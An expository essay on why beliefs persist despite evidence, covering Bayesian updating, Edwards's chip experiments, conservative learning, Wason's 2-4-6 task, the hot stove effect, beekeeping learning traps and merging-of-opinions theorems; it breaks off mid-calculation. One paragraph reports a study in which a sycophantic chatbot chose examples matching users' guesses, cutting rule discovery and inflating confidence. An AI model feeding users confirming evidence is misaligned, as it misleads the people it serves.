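# Why beliefs persist in the face of new evidence

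## Basic terms of belief and evidence

Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a person keeps a belief after seeing good evidence against it. Philosophers and economists study the same thing, usually under other names. For example, two people can read the same newspapers and live through the same events for twenty years, and still disagree about a plain matter of fact as firmly as they did at the start.

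Two people may still disagree after twenty years of reading the newspapers for several reasons. Sometimes at least one of them is irrational. In other cases, the evidence never bore on the point in dispute, or one of them started out so sure that twenty years of evidence was too little to change their mind. One may have misread the evidence, or reasoned towards an answer they wanted (a directional goal) rather than trying to get the answer right whatever it was (an accuracy goal). They may also disagree about which newspapers to believe. These causes can look identical from the outside, and telling them apart requires a few terms, most of them from probability theory.

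### Bayes' rule and the bags of chips

A person's prior is the probability they give a hypothesis before taking in a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 0.75 becomes 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. In symbols, for a hypothesis H, a rival R and evidence E:

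P(H|E) / P(R|E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|R)]

P(E|H) is the probability of seeing evidence E if hypothesis H is true. Evidence that is equally probable whether H is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in H, however vivid it is.

The standard illustration comes from Ward Edwards, an American psychologist who pioneered the experimental study of these questions in the 1960s. An experimenter has two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter flips a coin to choose a bag and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that the chosen bag is the mostly red one?

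The coin makes the prior odds 1 to 1. Each red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as probable from the mostly red bag, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. Because the draws are independent, the ratios multiply, and the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, in favor of the mostly red bag, which is a probability of about 0.97.

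Most people answered around 0.7, so a surplus of four red chips had moved them about as far as a single red chip should have, to odds of 7 to 3. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reissue of a 1968 text, described this as the general pattern. People's opinions change in an orderly way, roughly in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but it takes between two and five observations to move them as far as one should.

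Psychologists call slow updating "conservatism." The term "slow updating" is less ambiguous, because "conservatism" has other meanings in learning theory and in politics.

### How slow, and why

The shortfall appears across different sets of bags. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) ran three experiments that varied the priors, the amount of data and the strength of each chip as evidence. The shortfall was the same whatever the priors, and it stayed constant as chips accumulated. It shrank as each chip became less informative, so people came closest to Bayes' rule when the evidence was weak.

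*Gambling habits and Probability Judgements in a Bayesian Task Environment* (2024) compared gamblers, problem gamblers and people who do not gamble, and estimated how much weight their answers gave to the prior odds and to the likelihood ratio, both on a logarithmic scale. A person following Bayes' rule would give each a weight of 1. The estimated weights were 0.32 for the prior and 0.30 for the evidence, and problem gamblers did not differ from the rest. With a weight of 0.30 on the evidence, the predicted answer in Edwards's example is 0.73, close to the answers people gave half a century earlier.

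Here, people gave too little weight to the prior as well as to the evidence. Textbooks often describe slow updating as clinging to one's starting point, which would mean giving the prior too much weight. The answers clustered towards the middle of the scale, which suggests that some of the effect comes from how people turn beliefs into numbers.

Edwards mostly blamed aggregation. He thought people interpret each chip correctly but combine the evidence from several chips badly. *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) reviews the competing explanations, including attachment to a first guess and reluctance to use the ends of a probability scale. It also proposes that participants may not fully trust the experimenter. Such distrust would be reasonable, because in many of the classic experiments the draws were not random, and the experimenter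 could pick out a chip of the desired colour by touch.

A participant who suspects that the experimenter doesn't always show the true result of a random draw should treat each chip as a report that may be wrong. Suppose they think the experimenter shows the true colour 80% of the time and the wrong colour otherwise. If the bag is 70% red, the probability of seeing a red chip is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If it is 70% blue, the probability is 0.38. The likelihood ratio of a red chip therefore falls from 2.33 to 1.63, and after eight red and four blue chips the correct probability that the bag is mostly red is 0.88 instead of 0.97. A participant who applies Bayes' rule correctly can thus seem to update too little to an experimenter who assumes that everyone believes the instructions.

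*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows more generally that an agent who thinks a signal may come from an uninformative process will underreact to surprises in every experiment. No alternative theory of how the signal is produced makes the agent overreact in every experiment.

I would be wrong to let distrust carry the whole load, though.

For this alone to lower the answer in Edwards's example to 0.7, a participant would have to expect the wrong colour in more than a third of the draws. Some participants may have been that suspicious, but it is hard to believe that most were.

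People can also revise their beliefs too much. *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis* (Reani, Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem from an early study by David Eddy, in which 1% of a group of women have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is a little over 8, so a woman with a positive result has odds of about 1 to 12, or a probability of 7.8%. Most of the physicians Eddy asked put the probability between 70% and 80%, because they gave the test result too much weight relative to the very low prior. Compared with errors of that size, Reani and colleagues consider the estimates in the chip experiments close to correct and only slightly too cautious, a more favorable judgment than Edwards's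 own.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) models both errors as the result of people perceiving a signal's strength imprecisely. They give weak signals too much weight and strong signals too little, and the error changes direction at some strength in between. In the model, people who perceive strength less precisely make larger errors of both kinds. This fits what Phillips and Edwards found when they made the chips weaker evidence, and it means that "people update too little" is more accurate for strong evidence than for evidence in general.

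For the two newspaper readers, the main point is that slow updating delays correction without preventing it. Someone who gives each chip 0.3 of its proper weight but retains what they learned from earlier chips needs a surplus of about 13 red chips to reach 0.97, instead of the 4 needed under Bayes' rule. If they are drawing from the mostly red bag, they need about 33 draws on average instead of 10. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, reached a similar conclusion in a more general setting: learners who underreact eventually forecast accurately, while learners who overreact may settle permanently on false forecasts. Such convergence results hold only under certain conditions, and no amount of data will shift some priors. But where the conditions hold, a delay of this kind is a poor explanation for a disagreement that outlasts decades of steady evidence.

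### Updating a quantity

Many disputes are about an amount, where the chip example is about a choice between two bags. How many people came to the demonstration? For questions like this, Bayes' rule takes another form:

new estimate = old estimate + (message − old estimate) × prior variance / (prior variance + perceived variance of the message)

The bracket (message − old estimate) is the surprise, the difference between what the person hears and what they thought. The prior variance measures how unsure they were about the old estimate, and the perceived variance of the message measures how much error they expect in it. The two variances determine a fraction between 0 and 1, and the person moves their estimate that fraction of the way toward the message. The formula assumes that uncertainty about both the old estimate and the message is bell-shaped, and that the message has no known bias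 in either direction.

Suppose a woman thinks 40,000 people attended, give or take 10,000, and a newspaper reports 60,000. If she thinks the newspaper's count is about as uncertain as her own, she moves half of the way to its figure, to 50,000. If she thinks the newspaper could easily be off by 30,000, she moves only one tenth of the way, to 42,000. The fraction drops that far because variance is the square of the typical error, so three times the error means nine times the variance.

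The formula uses the message's perceived accuracy, not its real accuracy. Two people with the same starting estimate and the same confidence in it can therefore read the same report and reach different new estimates, purely because they rate the newspaper differently. Someone who sees only the old and new estimates also cannot tell why an estimate changed only slightly. The woman who went from 40,000 to 42,000 may have distrusted the newspaper, or she may have trusted it well enough and been very sure of her own figure, give or take about 3,300.

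Each message also makes a person more confident by shrinking the variance of their estimate, so the next one moves them less. If every message is as uncertain as the original estimate was, the first moves the estimate half of the way to the message, the second a third of the way, and the hundredth about 1%. Someone with a lot of past evidence for a belief should therefore barely change it after one new report, which can look much like stubbornness. The formula never moves an estimate away from the message, so it leaves out whatever makes a person's estimate fall when they hear a higher number.

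### Fit, support and sound process

Arguments about stubborn beliefs often confuse questions that have different answers. One is whether the belief fits the evidence, meaning that nothing observed so far contradicts it. This standard is easy to meet. Eight red chips and four blue ones fit both the mostly red bag and the mostly blue bag, since each contains both colours. No run of draws, however long, could strictly rule out either bag.

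Evidence supports one hypothesis over another, so a claim that evidence supports a view is incomplete unless it names the alternative. The twelve chips favour the mostly red bag over the mostly blue one by about 30 to 1, but they favour it over a half-red, half-blue bag by less than 2 to 1. A person who never considered the half-and-half bag would be far too confident that the chips came from the mostly red one.

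A belief can also be judged by the process that produced it, which is sound if the person looked at a fair sample of the evidence, gave it the weight it deserved and considered the serious alternatives. A sound process can still end in a false belief. When Edwards's experimenter draws eight red and four blue, the bag is the mostly blue one about 3 times in 100, and a participant who did everything right will then be confident and wrong. Someone who picks the mostly red bag because red is their favourite colour will often be correct despite the poor reasoning.

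The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about facts, argues in its 2015 post *Key Insight* that Bayes' rule is only an instruction to multiply prior odds by a likelihood ratio and leaves open where either number should come from. A man who rates every study by whether it agrees with him can therefore apply the rule correctly and still learn nothing. To call his belief unreasonable, a critic has to look at how he arrived at the likelihood ratio, which a survey that records only his conclusion will not show.

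### Why climate change is a useful test

Public belief about climate change is a useful test case for these distinctions. Scientists have established that the planet is warming and that human activity, chiefly burning fossil fuels, is the main cause, so beliefs can be measured against a known answer. The public is still divided, in the United States largely along party lines. Pollsters have asked about the subject for decades, long enough for people who were only slow to update their beliefs to have done so, and experimenters have measured people's beliefs before and after showing them specific messages. One fact complicates the case: Americans with a political reason to doubt the finding also tend to trust climate scientists less.

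## Why a hypothesis that fits everything seen so far is kept

The simplest reason for a belief to last is that its holder has never seen anything to contradict it. A woman who has dealt only with honest mechanics keeps thinking that mechanics are honest, which isn't stubborn. Learning theorists, who work out mathematically which ways of forming beliefs lead to true ones, call a learner conservative if it keeps its hypothesis for as long as the hypothesis is consistent with the data seen. This differs from the slow updating that Edwards measured, because a conservative learner drops its hypothesis completely as soon as it sees a contradiction. The policy goes wrong when the hypothesis is false and the learner never sees data that contradict it.

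### Black ravens and green emeralds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes the case for conservative learning with the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black. A bold ornithologist concludes that all ravens are black after seeing the first black one, and keeps that conclusion unless she sees a raven of another colour. A skeptical ornithologist concludes only what her observations entail, so she gives no answer until she sees a white raven, and then says that not all ravens are black.

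If the sequence contains a white raven, the bold ornithologist and the skeptic both get the right answer when they reach it. If every raven is black, the bold ornithologist has been right since the first bird, while the skeptic never answers. So the bold method settles on the truth in both cases, and the skeptical method only in the first. The skeptic is correct that the next raven could always be white, so the bold ornithologist never learns that she has finished, even if she has held the right answer for forty years.

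Her success depends on which rule she starts with, because many rules fit the same sequence of birds. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with emeralds. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined before the date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. A learner who guesses green until a blue emerald appears will reach the truth in either case, since the first blue emerald reveals the date. A learner who always guesses that the change will come at the next possible date never reaches "all emeralds are green" when that is the truth. This argument for green holds only for a particular list of possibilities, and with other lists the same reasoning can favour grue. It also gives no reason to choose between two hypotheses that will always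 make identical predictions.

### Swans with exceptions

Conservative learning fails on a question similar to the one about ravens. Suppose an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. There can be any finite number of exceptions, so no observation can contradict either hypothesis. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either color could be the exception. If she starts out believing the first hypothesis and waits for a contradiction, she will keep believing it even if she sees only black swans for the rest of her life, because each could be another exception.

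The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repairs this with a majority rule. The ornithologist picks a cut-off, say 70%, and changes her mind whenever more than 70% of the swans she has seen are of the other colour. Suppose nearly all swans are black, but the first 100 she meets are white. She will believe in white swans until she has seen 234 black ones, when they make up just over 70% of the total. The exceptions run out, so the black share keeps rising towards 100% and she never changes her mind again. Any cut-off from 50% to just under 100% would eventually work, but it could take a very long time. If the first million swans were white, she would need to see more than 2.3 million black ones to pass the 70% cut-off.

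The majority rule works because it makes her give up her hypothesis when the evidence supports the other one, even if hers still fits everything she has seen. Many ordinary beliefs have the same form as the swan hypotheses. Someone who believes that "politicians in my party are honest, apart from a few bad apples" will keep believing it after any number of convictions if they wait for one that strictly refutes it.

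A false hypothesis can also be safe from contradiction without allowing exceptions. A child learning to talk mostly hears correct sentences, and if she picks up a grammar that is too permissive, every correct sentence will fit it. Jain, Lange and Zilles (2006), in *Consistent and Conservative Iterative Learning*, report a general result for learners who see only positive examples. Making sure that each guess fits all the data so far does not limit what they can learn, but refusing to drop a guess that still fits does. Some families of languages can be mastered, but not by a learner who is conservative in this second way, because success sometimes requires making a guess that is too broad and then abandoning it even though no example has contradicted it.

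A sentence marked as wrong can contradict a grammar that is too permissive, but such labels do not fully solve this problem for learners with poor memories. Jain and colleagues also studied learners who remember only their current guess and the latest example. They proved that a conservative policy reduces what these learners can master even when they see both correct and incorrect sentences, labelled as such.

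### Whether believing something is a reason to go on believing it

Some philosophers also defend epistemic conservatism, the view that believing a claim gives a person some reason to believe it. One argument for this view is that revising beliefs without good cause takes effort and gains nothing. A better argument comes from memory. Many people believe that E = mc² but have long forgotten the textbook or teacher that persuaded them. It seems wrong to say that they should now give up the belief, and epistemic conservatism can explain why.

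Richard Feldman objects to this view with the case of a detective who has narrowed a crime down to two suspects, Lefty and Righty, with equally good evidence against each. Suppose the detective found the evidence against Lefty first, concluded that Lefty did it, and only then found the evidence against Righty. If believing something is a reason to keep believing it, the detective now has more reason to blame Lefty than Righty, purely because of the order in which the evidence turned up. Most people think the detective should suspend judgment.

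Kevin McCain has answered with a more careful version of the thesis. A person may keep a coherent belief until something defeats it, and opposing reasons defeat it if they are at least as good as the person's own. The evidence against Righty is just as good, so the detective has to suspend judgment. This meets the objection but leaves the belief with very little weight of its own. The thesis now protects people mainly when they have no evidence at hand on either side, as with the forgotten physics lesson. In such cases the belief is plausibly a trace of evidence they once had. A Bayesian would say that the prior already includes that evidence, so counting the belief as a further reason would count the evidence twice.

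McCain's version does not justify the ornithologist who explains away black swans, either. Five hundred black swans in a row are consistent with everything she believes, but they give her far better reasons for the rival hypothesis than she has for her own.

### Tests that cannot fail

The ornithologist and the child take whatever data come, but people often choose what to look at, and they may miss the cases that would show their hypothesis is false. The British psychologist Peter Wason studied this in a 1960 experiment. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each set followed the rule. They announced the rule when they felt sure of it.

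Most people think of "increasing by 2" or "consecutive even numbers." They try 8-10-12, get a yes, perhaps try a few more triples of the same sort, and confidently announce their rule. Wason's rule was any three increasing numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Positive Bias* puts the success rate at 21%, with later replications around 20%. Wason also compared how often each participant tried triples that broke their current guess with how often they tried triples that fit it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which uses the same measure, notes that people who tried more triples that broke their guess found the rule sooner and more often.

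Psychologists usually classify the result as confirmation bias. Yudkowsky objects that looking only for positive examples is a different failing from trying to protect a belief one started with, and the experiment supports this distinction. Participants had thought of "increasing by 2" a minute earlier and would have lost nothing by dropping it. People can therefore become more confident in a false belief, and keep it, without wanting it to be true.

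Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called the habit a positive test strategy: people examine cases that they expect to have the property they are interested in. Whether such tests can expose a mistake depends on how the guess lies relative to the truth, and they set out five possibilities. For someone who guesses "increasing by 2," the possibilities look like this:

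| True rule | The guess is | Can a triple that increases by 2 expose the error? | Can any other triple expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | No | Yes, such as 2-4-7 |
| Three even numbers | partly right | Yes, such as 1-3-5 | Yes, such as 4-6-2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | Yes, such as 1-3-5 | No |
| Decreasing numbers | entirely wrong | Yes, every one | Yes, such as 6-4-2 |
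| Increasing by 2 | correct | There is no error | There is no error |

Participants in Wason's task could rule out the fourth row because they already knew that 2-4-6 obeyed the rule, but they could not tell which of the other rows they were in. Wason had deliberately put them in the top row, where every positive test produces a yes, so no number of positive tests could show them that their guess was wrong. In the third row, the usual advice to try cases that break one's own rule would be useless. The cases that should fail under a guess are the ones likely to prove it wrong only when the guess is too narrow.

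Participants did much better at Wason's task when it was framed as a search for two rules. In a 1980 version that Klayman and Ha describe, Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that every triple was either a "DAX" or a "MED." The DAX triples were the increasing ones and the MED triples were all the rest, so the problem was logically the same as Wason's. Participants tried even fewer triples that broke their guess about the DAX rule, so they had not become better at trying to refute themselves. But because the remaining triples now had a name, participants looked for a MED rule too, and they tested each rule by proposing examples of it. A person who thinks that DAX means "increasing by 2" might offer 2-4-7 as an example of a MED. The experimenter replies that it is a DAX, so a positive test of the MED rule has refuted the guess about DAX.

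### When positive tests are the efficient ones

Outside the laboratory, positive tests often expose errors faster than tests of cases the hypothesis rules out. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a rare disease, and a doctor uses a theory about its cause to identify 100 people as sufferers. If the doctor is right about 60 of them, the other 40 are healthy, and 40 sufferers have been missed. Examining someone the doctor identified reveals a mistake 40 times in 100. Examining someone from the rest of the town reveals one 40 times in 9,900, so the positive test is 99 times as likely to prove the doctor wrong.

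Klayman and Ha show that, in general, if a fraction p of all cases has the property and the hypothesis picks out about the same fraction, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose an error as a negative one. Positive tests are therefore the better choice whenever p is below a half, and Klayman and Ha argue that p is below a half for most things people investigate. It is below a half even for Wason's rule, because only about one in six random triples is in increasing order. His participants failed because their guess covered far fewer triples than the rule did, and every triple it covered also fit the rule.

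Unlike the doctor, who has a single theory, someone trying to discover a rule has many candidates, most of which they have not thought of. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, extended the argument to this case. They treat Wason's task as a version of twenty questions. Each answer eliminates every candidate rule that predicted the opposite, so the best question is one for which exactly half of the remaining candidates predict a yes. With 128 candidates, someone who could always find such a question would need seven questions.

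People cannot hold 128 candidates in mind, and most rules that people think of are sparse, meaning that they cover fewer than half of the possible cases. Suppose that each of the 128 rules covers 20% of cases and that the learner has seven of them in mind. If all seven predict a no to a question, on average about 24 of the 128 will predict a yes. If all seven predict a yes, about 31 will. That is closer to the ideal 64, though still well short of it, so the answer will on average eliminate more rules, including ones the learner has never thought of. In a simulation with these numbers in Perfors and Navarro (2009), *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, positive testing eliminated candidates faster than negative testing. As fewer rules remain that the learner hasn't thought of, the advantage fades and splitting the known candidates in half becomes the better method.

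All of this assumes that the rules are sparse, which logic does not guarantee, since every sparse rule has an opposite that covers everything else. Perfors and Navarro asked 16 people to list rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000. The participants produced 70 different rules, such as primes, perfect squares and multiples of 10, and very few of them covered most numbers. Navarro and Perfors explain this by arguing that a category is worth having when its members resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The members of a small group can be unusually alike, as 2, 4 and 6 are. The other single digits, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, have less in common, because a larger group includes so many pairs that their average similarity ends up close to the average for all pairs.

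This is a good defence of positive testing, but its calculation assumes that whether one rule covers a case is independent of whether another does. Wason's task badly violates that assumption, since every triple that increases by 2 also fits the broader rule of increasing numbers. Positive testing is efficient on average across many kinds of problem, but it can fail completely when one rule covers every case that another does, and people seldom know in advance which kind of problem they have.

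People can also miss the rule when someone else chooses the examples. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of the task in which a chatbot presented the triples. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated their guess and rated their confidence in it. When the chatbot chose at random from triples that obeyed the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. That fell to 8.4% when the chatbot was instructed to choose triples that matched the participant's guess, and to 5.9% when it had no instructions about which triples to choose. Participants whose chatbot had no such instructions also grew more confident, about as much as those whose chatbot was set up to agree with them.

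Batista and Griffiths show that a perfect Bayesian would be misled in the same way if she assumed the examples were random. A triple such as 8-10-12 is a much bigger coincidence if the rule is "even numbers" than if it is "increasing by 2." The likelihood ratio therefore favours the narrower rule, and each further matching triple adds to the evidence for it. Among participants who saw triples chosen to contradict their guess, 14.1% found the rule, and the difference from those who saw matching triples could easily be due to chance. One reason the contradicting triples didn't help more may be that a triple such as 2-8-14 refutes "increasing by 2" but not "increasing in equal steps."

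### Quitting too early

A negative test in Wason's task has no bad consequences, but in most of life, trying something one expects to go badly does, so people avoid it and stop getting the evidence that might have changed their minds.

Suppose that a slot machine pays a dollar with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and that the alternative is a sure 50 cents a turn. The machine is better by 10 cents a turn, but the player does not know that. She starts with a uniform prior, which treats every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s wins and f losses, Bayes' rule puts her estimate of the payout rate at

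(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

She plays the machine while this is at least 0.5, and switches to the sure 50 cents for good once it drops below.

The estimate is below 0.5 exactly when losses outnumber wins, so she quits the first time she is one loss behind. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 she loses the first turn and quits immediately. With probability 0.6 she wins it and is one ahead. To quit from there she has to slip back by one and then by one more, and each slip has the same probability x. Therefore

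x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Because she wins more often than she loses, she has some chance of never falling behind, so the smaller solution, 0.4/0.6, is the right one.

So two-thirds of such players give up the better option for good. Four in ten do so after a single turn, and almost half within three turns. These players all reason correctly from the evidence. A player who loses her only turn estimates the payout rate at one third, as Bayes' rule prescribes, and her estimate stays there because she never plays again.

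The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the machine paid with probability 0.4, some players would win early and think too well of it, but they would keep playing, and eventually every one of them would lose enough to change her mind. Players would take five turns on average to leave the machine. A more patient player, who waits until she is five losses behind, wrongly gives up the good machine only 13% of the time, but she takes 25 turns on average to leave the bad one, which costs her money.

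Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones. They offered it as an alternative to the common view that people and organisations avoid risk and resist change because of their character. Someone may avoid a risky option without disliking risk, because it turned out badly once and they had no reason to try it again.

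The effect occurs even when people sample less of what they think is worse without quitting altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner whose payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. She takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive and just one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the ten later draws dilute them and her expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, the single later draw dilutes them much less and her expected final average is −2/3. Over all possible starts, her expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners finish below zero.

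She could avoid some of this by giving a small sample less weight, as Bayes' rule requires. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners who sample more of what they like are not biased on average, but more than half of them end up with an estimate below the average they expected at the start. A minority end up further above it, which offsets the low estimates. The bias also shrinks as the samples grow, so it matters most where a bad impression ends the contact. Denrell suggests this is one reason people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who decides not to trust a stranger does not find out how the stranger would have behaved.

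### Learning traps

The slot machine misleads people only because it pays at random, but *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) showed that people can get stuck in the same way when every outcome is predictable. In the experiment, 101 participants played beekeepers visiting hives. The bees varied in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern (striped or spotted). A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two of these four features, such as spots and antennae, so a quarter of the varieties were dangerous. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and walking away earned nothing.

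Participants made 64 such choices. One group always found out whether the bees were friendly, even after walking away, while the other found out only by harvesting. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 81.5% of the time and the second 71.5%. The second group's choices also followed a rule about a single feature more closely, such as "avoid spotted bees." On average, the second group estimated that about 36% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28% in the first group and a true figure of 25%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

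A beekeeper who avoids all spotted bees never gets stung, so her rule fits everything that happens to her from then on. This is Wason's trap again. Bees without spots are all safe, as she believes, and she harvests only from them, so every harvest is a positive test that cannot fail. Spotted bees without antennae are also safe and would prove her wrong, but she never harvests from them.

In Rich and Gureckis's simulations of the task, the trap required both selective attention and feedback that depended on the learner's own choices. Some simulated learners got feedback only when they harvested. Others got feedback on the same number of turns, chosen at random, and did not get stuck, so missing information alone does not produce the trap. The trap also disappeared when the simulated learners could not narrow their attention to particular features.

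In *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), people fell into the trap even when the experimenters changed the task in ways that should have helped them. About 20% of participants learned the correct rule, and about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version of the task with three features and 456 participants, in which a sting lost three times what a harvest earned. When people learned the outcome of every choice, 72% finished with the correct rule and 5% with a one-feature rule. When they learned the outcome only by harvesting, the figures were 48% and 21%.

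Liu and colleagues also varied the order in which the bees appeared. Some participants met their first dangerous bee before they had seen all the friendly kinds, which made one feature seem to explain everything. Of those who learned outcomes only by harvesting, 43% ended with a one-feature rule, twice the share under a random order, so a misleading start can evidently do lasting harm. Another sequence was meant to protect people by showing every friendly kind before the first dangerous bee, but it left 29% with a one-feature rule, no better than a random order.

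More experience of the same kind does not correct the false belief either. In the second of three experiments in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), 19 trapped participants took another 64 turns on their own, and none learned the correct rule. Others spent those turns watching a partner, actually a computer program, and saw its choices but not its winnings. When the partner followed the correct rule, a third of the trapped participants escaped. In the third experiment, when the experimenters also told participants the partner's rule in words, 80% did.

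A partner stuck in the other one-feature trap helped much less, even though that partner harvested from exactly the bees that the participant wrongly avoided. Fewer than 10% of trapped participants escaped the trap by watching such a partner, and just over 30% escaped when they also read the partner's rule. Budiono and colleagues suggest that trapped participants may have judged the partner incompetent. For example, a woman who avoids spotted bees sees her partner, who avoids bees with antennae, turn down half of the hives that she knows to be safe. This gives her a fair reason to ignore him when he approaches a spotted bee.

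## When long-run data overrules a prior, and when it cannot

The trapped beekeepers kept a false rule because following it kept them away from the hives that would have refuted it. Someone who records the weather every day doesn't have this problem, because she gets the same evidence whatever she believes. Two theorems describe what such a learner can expect. First, a Bayesian is certain that she will converge to the truth about any question her observations would eventually settle. Second, two Bayesians who agree on what is possible and see the same data will come to make the same predictions, however different their initial probabilities were.

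Bayesians often cite these theorems when critics complain that their method lets people start from any prior they like. The theorems also make long disagreements puzzling. The two readers have read the same newspapers for twenty years, so their views should have moved closer together unless one of the conditions isn't met.

### Convergence and merging

Suppose that a woman called Ruth watches a coin that someone tosses forever, and wonders whether it will land heads more than half of the time in the long run. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a result in 1953 that covers her case, and Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, give an exact statement of it. Let H be any hypothesis whose truth the whole infinite sequence of tosses would settle, P(H) Ruth's prior for it, and Pₙ(H) her probability for it after n tosses. Then

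P( Pₙ(H) → 1 if H is true, and Pₙ(H) → 0 if H is false ) = 1

The outer P is also Ruth's prior, so the theorem describes how she expects her beliefs to change, and they may not change that way. Someone who starts out certain that the coin lands heads one time in three is just as sure that his beliefs will converge to the truth, but if the coin is fair, they never will. *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* credits this objection to the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman, among others.

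*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews results that the statistician David Freedman published in the 1960s. When a process has finitely many possible outcomes, like a coin toss or a die roll, a learner's beliefs will close in on the true chances if and only if her prior gives some probability to every range of values around the truth, however narrow. The only exceptions are freak runs of data. For processes with infinitely many possible outcomes, Freedman constructed priors that meet this condition and still lead the learner to become certain of a particular false hypothesis.

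David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the theorem about two people in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out the proof. Suppose that Ruth and a man called Omar see the same data, and that Ruth gives zero probability to every event that Omar does. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event. Ruth is then certain that dₙ will shrink to zero. If Omar also gives zero probability to every event that Ruth does, he is certain of it too.

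A special case shows why. Suppose Omar thinks there is a 1% chance that Ruth's whole view is right. He must then give any data at least 1% of the probability she gives them, so the ratio of her probability to his can never exceed 100. Each new observation multiplies this ratio by the probability she forecast for it divided by the probability he forecast. If their forecasts kept differing noticeably, Ruth would expect the ratio to grow without limit. Since it can't, she must expect their forecasts to converge.

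QuantEcon simulates two people with opposite views of a coin. One reasons as if she had already seen one head and eight tails, the other as if he had seen eight heads and one tail, so they put the chance of heads at 11% and 89%. After they both see n real tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by 7/(n + 9), which is about 6 percentage points after 100 tosses and 1 point after 600. Their views of the whole future merge more slowly. In a run with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the distance between those views, dₙ, was still 0.23 after 600 tosses. The one-point gap still mattered because each of them knew the coin's bias to within about two points by then.

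Between them, the theorems need the following:

- Each learner updates by Bayes' rule, and both see the same data.
- The data, continued forever, would settle the question.
- Neither learner gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible. If their shared predictions are also to be right, they must not have ruled out the truth and everything close to it.
- There is no deadline.

### Priors of zero

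Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the data. In QuantEcon's example, two people watch the same coin, one certain that it lands heads 30% of the time and the other certain that it does so 75% of the time. Their forecasts for the next toss differ by 45 percentage points, however many tosses they have seen. Even if the coin lands heads 750 times in 1,000, the first person has to attribute the result to luck, because he gave every other rate zero probability.

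Two people can also consider some of the same possibilities but not others. Suppose Ruth thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 30% or 50%, Omar thinks it is either 50% or 75%, and each considers their two options equally likely. If the true figure is 50%, both will find out with enough flips, and their predictions will merge. If it is 30%, Ruth will find out, but Omar, who has excluded that figure, will become certain of 50%. The data can therefore either eliminate their partial disagreement or make it total.

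The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have shown that, in general, two Bayesians who watch the same growing stream of data are certain to end up either in full agreement about its future or as far apart as possible. A chapter of *Essays on Learning and Induction* calls this the Bayesian consensus-or-polarization law. The law makes eventual agreement seem much less typical, because the two can polarize if a single possibility that only one of them takes seriously turns out to be true.

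It is hard to tell from someone's behaviour whether their prior is zero or very small, because the two look the same over a short period. A man who says that nothing could change his mind may just have a very small prior.

### Too little evidence for the time available

Suppose that the prior odds against a hypothesis are a million to one, and that each observation favours it with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. After n observations the odds are 1.1ⁿ to a million, and they become even when

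n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 145

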